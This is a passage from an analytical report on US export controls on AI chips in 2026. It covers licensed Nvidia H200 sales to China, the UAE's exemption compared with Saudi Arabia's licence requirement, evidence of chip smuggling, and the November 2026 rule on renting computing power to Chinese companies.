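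Nvidia's reason for stopping is less clear. Beijing was holding back import approvals, and Congress was scrutinizing the company's China business after Huang's resignation. Either could explain the decision. Nvidia could resume shipments under its existing licences unless BIS revokes them or China refuses the chips.

AMD holds about a third of the approvals, or 40 per cent measured by computing power. In response to the records, it said only that it complies with American export rules. Nvidia's sales therefore do not give the total for both companies.

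### Beijing's import permits

Chinese companies wanted American chips. Some may have inflated their requests, but few would go through a licence application for hundreds of thousands of chips they did not intend to buy. The Chinese government was the main obstacle once BIS approved the sales. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told CNBC that H200 sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports.

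In 2025 Beijing told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips altogether. For the H200 it decided on each import separately, much as BIS decides on each export, so every sale needed permission from both governments. James linked the restrictions to China's pursuit of semiconductor independence and thought the H200 had come too late, because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

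The restrictions make more sense as a way to protect Huawei's future sales than its current ones, since Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand. Huawei and its suppliers have to invest years ahead in factories and memory, and they can do so more confidently if they know that Chinese data centres will still need their chips. Developers also have a stronger reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips if they can't count on getting Nvidia's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same reasoning about software to argue for selling American chips to China. Beijing's earlier complaint about "backdoors" in the H20 suggests that it also wants to keep American chips out of sensitive systems.

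Allowing some H200 imports also fits this strategy. Huawei's chips are weakest at training large models, and China is short of the high-bandwidth memory that every H200 contains. A few permits help companies such as ByteDance keep up with American developers without giving Nvidia the whole market. The 2026 purchases also support one possible explanation for the H20's failure, that Beijing was waiting for a better chip, although it still did not want unlimited numbers of H200s.

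According to James, each buyer had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. He understood the allowance to be up to 100,000 chips per company. This does not match the BIS records, which list 75,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent, or 150,000 chips each including AMD's. BIS may have approved more after May, or his figure may be rough.

Chinese companies can't just put the remaining chips in Malaysia or Singapore, because BIS presumes denial of licences for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. Hong Kong may be the only place that suits both governments, because Beijing treats it as outside the mainland and American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020. H200s were accumulating there in November while Beijing held back approvals, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of the chips behind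 Nvidia's $2.4 billion may therefore have been in warehouses.

Chinese companies can use chips installed outside the mainland. ByteDance's engineers in Beijing, for example, could train a model over a network on servers in Hong Kong. A rule that keeps H200s out of the mainland reserves mainland data centres for Chinese chips, but Chinese developers lose little computing power as long as someone installs the H200s nearby.

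### Pressure inside BIS

Two of the three people who told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster also said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc. A few days earlier, Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) reported for National Public Radio, in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

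If the accounts are right, Kessler did not necessarily break any rules, because one department's objection cannot block a licence. It would be more serious if staff issued licences before the other departments could appeal, but neither report shows whether this happened. The Information wrote in November about pressure "in recent months", which suggests that at least some of the pressure came after the approvals in the committee's records.

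Officials have defended the process only in general terms. Asked about the House records, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing involves "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies" and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The reply does not answer the allegation, because Kessler could have consulted the other departments and then overruled them. Commerce also pointed to the additional security requirements in the January rule.

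The application and approval dates do not show that BIS rushed the early approvals. Nvidia applied to supply Tencent on 19 December, and BIS had approved 75,000 H200s for Tencent by 11 May. That is less than five months, but longer than the normal limit of 90 days. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year. The dates give no information about the later approvals.

Other reports describe BIS as slow in general and heavily dependent on Kessler. The bureau had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. More than 20 people familiar with the bureau said it was struggling with its workload, which included tariff investigations as well as reviews of AI chip exports. Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself and told companies to "simply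 call him to have a license approved". In early 2025 officials suspended all licence processing for months, according to Transport Topics.

This makes The Information's account more plausible. If nearly every application waits for the same official, that official can move some of them to the front. The arrangement also favours companies with good access to the government. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Teter also helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million, which urged Congress to let the industry keep selling to China. Lobbying is legal, and a company applying for unusual licences has good reason to talk to the officials who decide on them. But BIS had fewer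 experienced staff to check what Nvidia told it. The other departments' independent views were supposed to make up for that, but their objections may have had no effect.

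## Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in 2026

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Eight months later G42 no longer needed a licence for such chips, but Humain still did.

### The Emirati exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the Emirates from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of close allies, on 10 July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Exporters can send A:5 countries many military and dual-use goods under a general exception instead of individual licences. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the Emirates is the only member of the group outside the international agreements governments use to coordinate export controls.

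BIS made separate arrangements for AI chips. It kept the licence requirement for the Emirates as a whole and exempted these buyers:

- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected press reports that described controlled goods as licence-free for the whole country. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that shares a chairman with G42, still needs licences, but BIS promised to favourably review applications involving it.

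Unlike a licence, the exemption sets no limit on the number of chips, though the final agreement between the governments may contain an annual quota, as the draft of May 2025 did. CSIS had worried that chips sold for civilian use might end up in military programmes, but the Emirati armed forces can now buy chips themselves.

The exemption also changes who has a say in Washington. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no part in that decision, although both can review ordinary licence applications. G42's licences had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate within the administration.

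Washington kept strong leverage over G42 because the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. The rule does not define what becoming a U.S. company would involve. A change of headquarters alone would give the United States less control than a change of ownership.

### The reasons Commerce gave

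Commerce had justified the 2025 approvals on the grounds of American dominance in AI, but in July 2026 it gave mainly military and economic reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the Emirates had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It did not describe that role. It also cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the Emirates' position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Emirates also reaffirmed its promise to match its data-centre investments with investments in American data centres.

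These are reasons to reward an ally, but help in a war does not make a Chinese company less likely to rent G42's chips. The more relevant reason is that the Emirates enforces its own export controls and lets BIS keep an officer in the country. That officer has a difficult job because smuggling networks might exploit the country's status and its excellent transport connections, a risk BIS acknowledged in the same rule.

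Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, objected to the exemption because of the Trump family's business interests. She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. If so, he had much closer ties to the family than MGX's use of the company's digital currency had suggested. The purchase would not show that the stake influenced the rule, and the war gave the administration a separate, obvious motive for the exemption.

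### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia received nothing comparable. The July rule contains no provision for it, and the kingdom remains in D:4.

| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Country group | A:5 | D:4 |
| Licence for government agencies | No | Yes |
| Licence for the main national AI company | Not for G42, until 6 April 2027 | Yes, for Humain |
| Licence for large American cloud companies | Not for the eight on the list | Yes |
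| Limit on the number of chips | None in the rule | Set in each licence |

In practice, the November 2026 rule confirmed the licence requirement that already applied to Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as restoring earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but BIS had written in July that it was already enforcing the requirement for D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia.

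However, it left Saudi Arabia at a disadvantage to some of the countries that BIS was newly restricting. When BIS extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, it made an exception for American-owned buyers, provided the exporter reports the sale. Morrison Foerster mentions this exception only for those five countries. On that reading, Amazon can install GB300s in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one to install them in Riyadh.

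No further licence for Humain has become public since November 2025, but BIS normally keeps licences confidential, so this is weak evidence that there are none. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that AMD chips are in use in the kingdom, and these chips are powerful enough to need a licence. Humain may not have needed another one for them, because Commerce had already approved the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, which could include AMD chips.

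### What Humain has running

On 1 September 2026 Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation and was more than 90 per cent full, according to *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). One customer, the Saudi commerce ministry, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

Humain gave the capacity in megawatts, but its later plans were for about 6,000 processors of the same type in 14 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.1 megawatts would hold around 470 chips, which is a little over 1 per cent of the approved number and equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the autumn quarter probably came to 65 to 90 times as much. The comparison leaves out Humain's AMD systems, whose size TradeArabia does not give, and any Nvidia chips that had arrived but were not yet running. Even so, Nvidia probably sold China far more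 computing power than Humain had in operation.

The quantity approved in 2025 was therefore not what held Humain back, though the security conditions may have delayed deliveries. Most of its data centres did not exist yet:

- At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, Humain and its partner DataVolt had just begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
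- For a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, Humain was still seeking a builder in October, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported. The contract is worth an estimated $1 billion.
- Amazon's separate cloud project was due to launch by the end of the year, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*.

Electricity is another constraint. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a state infrastructure fund agreed in November to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks this down into $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for grid connections that could eventually supply a gigawatt. Nexithon interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer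 than chips. Humain might have the power ready when it gets more licences, or it might pay for a grid that few customers use.

The planned Emirati programme is much larger. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American companies on the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In mid-November, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still stated that Nvidia "will supply" the cluster's chips. It is hard to tell from that wording how far construction had got, and the Emirates also has data centres elsewhere, including Microsoft's. Washington has clearly given the Emirates easier access to chips, but that does not mean the Emirates has put them to use faster.

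### The October expansion and its customers

In October Humain announced plans with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts of AI capacity and about 27,000 processors. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) repeats the breakdown from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

| Part of the expansion | Megawatts | Target date |
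|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips (about 6,000) | 14 | From the last quarter of 2026 |
| Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer | 50 | June 2027 |
| Rubin chips for Humain's cloud | 20 | July or August 2027 |

The two Rubin projects, with about 21,000 processors in total, still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts were additional to its earlier targets, but at least some probably were not. In September it had planned to expand its own cloud from 1.1 to 35.1 megawatts by 2027. That increase of 34 megawatts matches the capacity that the October plan does not reserve for the American customer.

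Humain may need another licence for the expansion. A Rubin processor is more than twice as fast as one in a GB300, according to Nvidia's published speeds, so the whole expansion would equal roughly 50,000 GB300 processors. That exceeds the 2025 approval if Commerce was counting single processors, but fits within it if Commerce was counting two-processor modules. The American customer could also have its own licence.

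This customer, which Humain has not named, would get 60 per cent of the new capacity. Its share is the same size as the first phase that Elon Musk announced for xAI in 2025, but Musk's phase was to use GB300s. Other projects also depend on foreign companies. The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of Oxagon's first 100 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. EnterpriseAM reported that the first data centre of Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco was meant for Luma AI, an American video company. Humain had led a $900 million investment in Luma.

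Renting chips to American companies adds to American computing power but does little to make Saudi businesses and ministries depend on American technology, which was the purpose of exporting the American AI stack. The kingdom may even gain influence over the American companies that rent its chips, including Luma, in which it is also an investor.

The argument fits Humain's own 34 megawatts better, at least for hardware. Besides Nvidia and AMD, Humain has signed deals with the American chip companies Qualcomm and Groq. Its choice of models is much less American. It develops its own Arabic models, and in August it announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral (2026) to promote "sovereign AI" in the region. On 1 November the Saudi oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain, according to Nexithon. Fortune reported that Aramco has spoken openly about using models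 from China's DeepSeek. Sriram Krishnan measures dominance by market share, and by that measure Saudi Arabia is so far good evidence of American success in chips, but not in models or applications.

### War and the turmoil at Nvidia

The war with Iran led the administration to reward the Emirates, but it also put data centres there in danger. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Abu Dhabi campus's size and large power and cooling systems make it harder to hide than most targets. Oxagon is much farther from Iran, though the Houthis have fired missiles farther than the distance from Yemen to Oxagon.

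An AI developer that saves its progress can restart a training run elsewhere after an attack if it has spare chips, but a Saudi ministry that keeps its data in the kingdom for legal or political reasons has fewer alternatives. The more of the US AI industry that moves to the Gulf, the more computing power American companies could lose in an Iranian attack. The strikes apparently did not end Gulf governments' enthusiasm, since Humain announced most of its 2026 projects after them.

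Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive, though they might lose momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, check more carefully who used its chips and announce fewer new deals.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported, so the Gulf was only briefly without its main contact at the company. The political effects may last longer, because the affair strengthened calls in Congress for stricter chip controls. If officials become reluctant to approve sales, Humain is more exposed than G42, because G42 needs no approval until April.

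### Evidence of diversion

Warren cited "reported concerns" about the diversion of technology to China, but she named no case involving G42 or Humain in her statement. Fortune reported that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology. These agreements give officials a reason to watch the kingdom closely, but they are not evidence that American chips have been diverted.

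The five countries that BIS added in the November rule because of diversion risks are all outside the Gulf. BIS already required licences for Saudi Arabia and for most buyers in the Emirates, so it had no need to add them. Their absence from the list therefore doesn't show how BIS rates the risk in either country.

Humain's small cloud is slightly better evidence, because a company that keeps more than 90 per cent of its cluster busy is unlikely to have sent many of those chips elsewhere. However, a few hundred processors are a poor test of the safeguards for 35,000, and a busy cluster can still have Chinese customers. TradeArabia reports that Humain's AMD systems serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" but does not name them.

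The November rule affects both countries mainly through rented computing. It requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than about 200 GB300 processors supply. G42's exemption does not cover this requirement, because BIS specified in July that approved buyers must still obey its separate rules on prohibited uses and users. The rule therefore limits the business G42 can do with Chinese companies using its licence-free chips, although BIS still has to find out who G42's customers are.

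## Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries, rented computing and the rule of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, licensed sales probably brought Nvidia's Chinese customers about 100,000 H200s. Chinese companies seem to have got far more American computing power in three other ways:

- Smugglers took chips into China in breach of US export rules.
- Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies bought chips for data centres outside China. These sales have needed a licence since November 2023, but for a year exporters could not be sure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still enforced this.
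- Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres, which was generally lawful until November 2026.

The most advanced chips licensed for sale to China are ones like the H200. Smugglers and foreign data centres could also supply Blackwells, which President Trump had said China should not get.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They relied largely on press reports and other evidence of the black market. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents for all years through 2025. Both estimates could be right if smuggling grew quickly in 2025 or shifted to more powerful chips.

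SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, putting the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could power about a million of them. A million H100s have roughly the computing power of all the chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026, and about ten times that of the chips Nvidia probably sold under licence in the autumn quarter. If many of the chips in China are Blackwells, their total computing power is higher.

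Public customs data provide some of the evidence of smuggling. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures. The gap alone proves little, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

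The prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis values the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for the year, and believes that even more chips reach China through the United States.

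Nanos and colleagues call the smuggling undeniable. Their evidence for it is stronger than their evidence for the figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its clients. The servers in China's import statistics went through Chinese customs, so if they held restricted chips, Beijing was, oddly, letting in Nvidia chips from Malaysia while it held back permits for licensed H200s. Customs officers may not have asked what the servers contained.

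### Prosecutions in the United States

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A few weeks earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over a scheme that sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They did not charge Super Micro.

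The cases are a poor guide to how many chips are smuggled. At $22,000 to $30,000 a chip, the $160 million in the Texas case would buy between 5,000 and 7,500 H200s, a small fraction of any of the central estimates. Prosecutors may be finding only a small part of the trade, or the estimates may be too high.

The two announcements on 8 December were also awkward together, because the government was punishing people for exporting the H200 just after deciding to license it. This is legally consistent, since smugglers avoid both the licence conditions and the government's 25 per cent. But after that day it was harder to argue that the H200 was simply too dangerous to export to China.

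### Megaspeed and Nvidia's defence

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American officials suspect that it also illegally diverted Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker deals worth $12 billion between the company and Nvidia. A headline displayed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts the resulting sales to China at more than $7 billion. The two figures may measure different things, and the $12 billion is not an estimate of smuggling, because Megaspeed could lawfully rent out chips that it kept in Malaysia.

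The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation, which appears in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the departments still referred only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Singapore had separately investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia.

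Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If he did hold back for that reason, the trade truce affected the enforcement of existing rules as well as the making of new ones.

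Nvidia also briefly lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, because of the case. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, and returned less than two weeks later. On 3 December he testified before the Senate. PBS News reported that he apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of any diversion.

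Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek, though senators signalled that their own investigation would continue. His defence and his admission about smuggling can both be true, because much of what Nvidia makes reaches its final user through server makers and distributors, and any of them, or their customers, can divert a server that Nvidia sold lawfully. Nvidia has also argued that smuggled chips are a poor choice for a data centre because it will not service them.

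How much Nvidia should have known is harder to judge. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told House committees that the company did not know where every controlled chip was. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed counts in its favour, but the company made it only after the government had asked for its records.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Under the 2023 headquarters rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence to buy AI chips, just as its parent in China does. The Diffusion Rule made this uncertain, largely by accident.

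The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries originally had its own provision in the regulations. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips, class 3A090.a, into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could not tell whether the older one still applied to these chips. The part covering the weaker class, 3A090.b, had not moved, so exporters could be surer of needing a licence for those chips than for more powerful ones such as Blackwell.

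BIS sent the White House a replacement for the Diffusion Rule that might have settled the matter. It submitted the rule for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies meanwhile had to decide for themselves how much legal risk to take.

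On 31 May 2026, more than a year after raising the question, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never suspended the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the reason that the requirement was older than the rule. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring agreed that this closed the gap. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the requirement covers both the chips and servers containing them.

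The guidance did little about chips already abroad. Legitimate data-centre operators could keep using and servicing theirs "until further notice". BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, so it may have suspected that some had sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries during the year when the rules were unclear. There is no public count of any such sales.

### Why renting was lawful

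A Chinese company could rent chips without using a smuggler or a foreign subsidiary. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In BIS's view, an export happened when someone sent hardware, software or controlled technology abroad. An engineer in Beijing who runs a program on a server in Malaysia receives only the results.

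That view was sensible in 2009, when few people rented supercomputers from another country. By 2025 it meant that a Chinese company could rent GB300s in Malaysia even though BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell it the same chips. The server's owner often needed no licence either, because Malaysia and Singapore were not in the country groups to which exports needed one before the Diffusion Rule.

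Chinese developers made considerable use of data centres abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, while DeepSeek still trained in China. Outsiders do not know what share of Chinese training took place abroad, and they can infer little from a company's location, since its engineers can work in Beijing whichever data centre they use.

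### The licence for data centres

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule to restrict such rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS was mainly worried about the training and running of advanced models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

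"Significant" means more than 12 million in combined total processing performance (TPP). Divided by the TPP of each chip, the threshold comes to:

| Chip | Approximate number at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 5,070 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 570 |
| Nvidia GB300, one processor | 200 |

The threshold is low compared with the clusters that train leading models. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so its cluster was more than two and a half times the threshold. The final training run took about two months. A developer could complete the same run in about five months on 750 chips without exceeding the threshold, though today's leading models need far more computing power than V3 did.

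According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Owners therefore cannot avoid it just by splitting a cluster between buildings. Separate sites that do none of these things each have their own allowance. Running a finished model is easier to divide between unlinked sites than training one, because each site can serve its own customers.

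The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If a Malaysian company buys 5,000 GB300s for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to Tencent, the company needs a licence at that point, even if the original sale was lawful. A server maker also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made machine in which American parts make up only a small share of the value.

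Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. A data centre can get a licence to serve ByteDance with GB300s, while Nvidia still faces a presumption of denial if it tries to sell ByteDance those chips. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer and the US government can put pressure on the owner, whereas neither can easily recover a chip from Shanghai.

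BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on TikTok or products in an online shop, because it did not consider them the same security threat. The exemption will be hard to police because companies can use much the same chips to recommend videos and to train language models, and the owner of a data centre may not know which a customer is doing.

The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because chips rented there are not sent abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from China. American officials could at least inspect these centres, but a Chinese developer would get much the same computing power.

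### Countries, exemptions and deadlines

The rule restored the pre-Diffusion Rule licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions or a worse position in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

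American-owned companies can still receive chips in the five added countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. This exempts them from the licence requirement for those countries, but apparently not from the one for Chinese customers. For example, Amazon would still need a licence to install GB300s in Malaysia if it knew from the start that it would rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba.

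Different parts of the rule have different deadlines, and the dates below combine those given by Morrison Foerster and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Qualifying shipments already on their way must have arrived |
| 19 January 2027 | The period for public comments ends |
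| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold must have a licence to continue |

A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is milder than a fine but effective, because data centres have to buy new chips every few years. BIS may have chosen it because its power over computing services is less certain than its power over shipments. The rule also contains claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful, which Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge. A company that rented out chips before November has a good defence, given the bureau's own advice of 2009 and 2014.

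### The role of Treasury and the White House

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule on remote access to US AI technology. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

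BIS probably mentioned this because of the quarrel over Megaspeed. Only days before, Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late. The Information had suggested that finishing the rule might help Commerce answer its critics, but the announcement credited Bessent's Treasury Department instead. BIS still has to carry out the rule and decide the licences. If its leaders disagree with the policy, case-by-case review gives them wide discretion to soften it.

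John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Until November, however, Chinese companies could still rent the chips that the administration would not let them buy.

### How much the rule may slow Chinese developers

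Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, *The Business Times* reports. This is the most specific evidence of how much rented chips matter to a Chinese developer, and it suggests that computing power is a real constraint in China, as opponents of chip sales argue. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot could still use smaller installations below the threshold, and a data centre might get a licence to serve it.

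Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of SemiAnalysis' work. The threshold encourages this, because it limits large clusters more than scattered small ones. More training in China should increase demand there for licensed H200s, Huawei's Ascends and smuggled Blackwells. Developers would probably lose computing power in the short term, because Huawei already had more orders than it could fill and Beijing decides how many H200s to let in. If the shortage made smuggled chips more valuable, part of the trade would move from lawful business to smuggling, where officials could no longer observe it.

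The commercial effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business.

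Much of that business may come back, because delayed orders can still go ahead, some owners will get licences, and others can look for non-Chinese tenants. The figure still gives a rough idea of how heavily the region's data centres relied on Chinese customers. Losing the business, even temporarily, also reduces America's market share, which is the administration's own measure, since a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips adds to that share whoever rents them. For rented computing, officials in Treasury and the White House evidently cared more about denying China the chips than about market share.

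Enforcement will depend heavily on what data-centre owners find out about their customers. BIS expects them to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer can hide its owners, and the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. BIS has lost about a fifth of its staff since 2024 and now has to license data centres around the world and most large chip sales to five more countries. The reaction of suppliers and banks suggests that BIS won't have to catch every violator. A large cluster needs loans, servers and repairs for years, and the companies that provide them have a lot to lose by ignoring the rule. A small operator that already has its chips and wants no more from American suppliers has much less to fear.

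## Bills in Congress on chip licences

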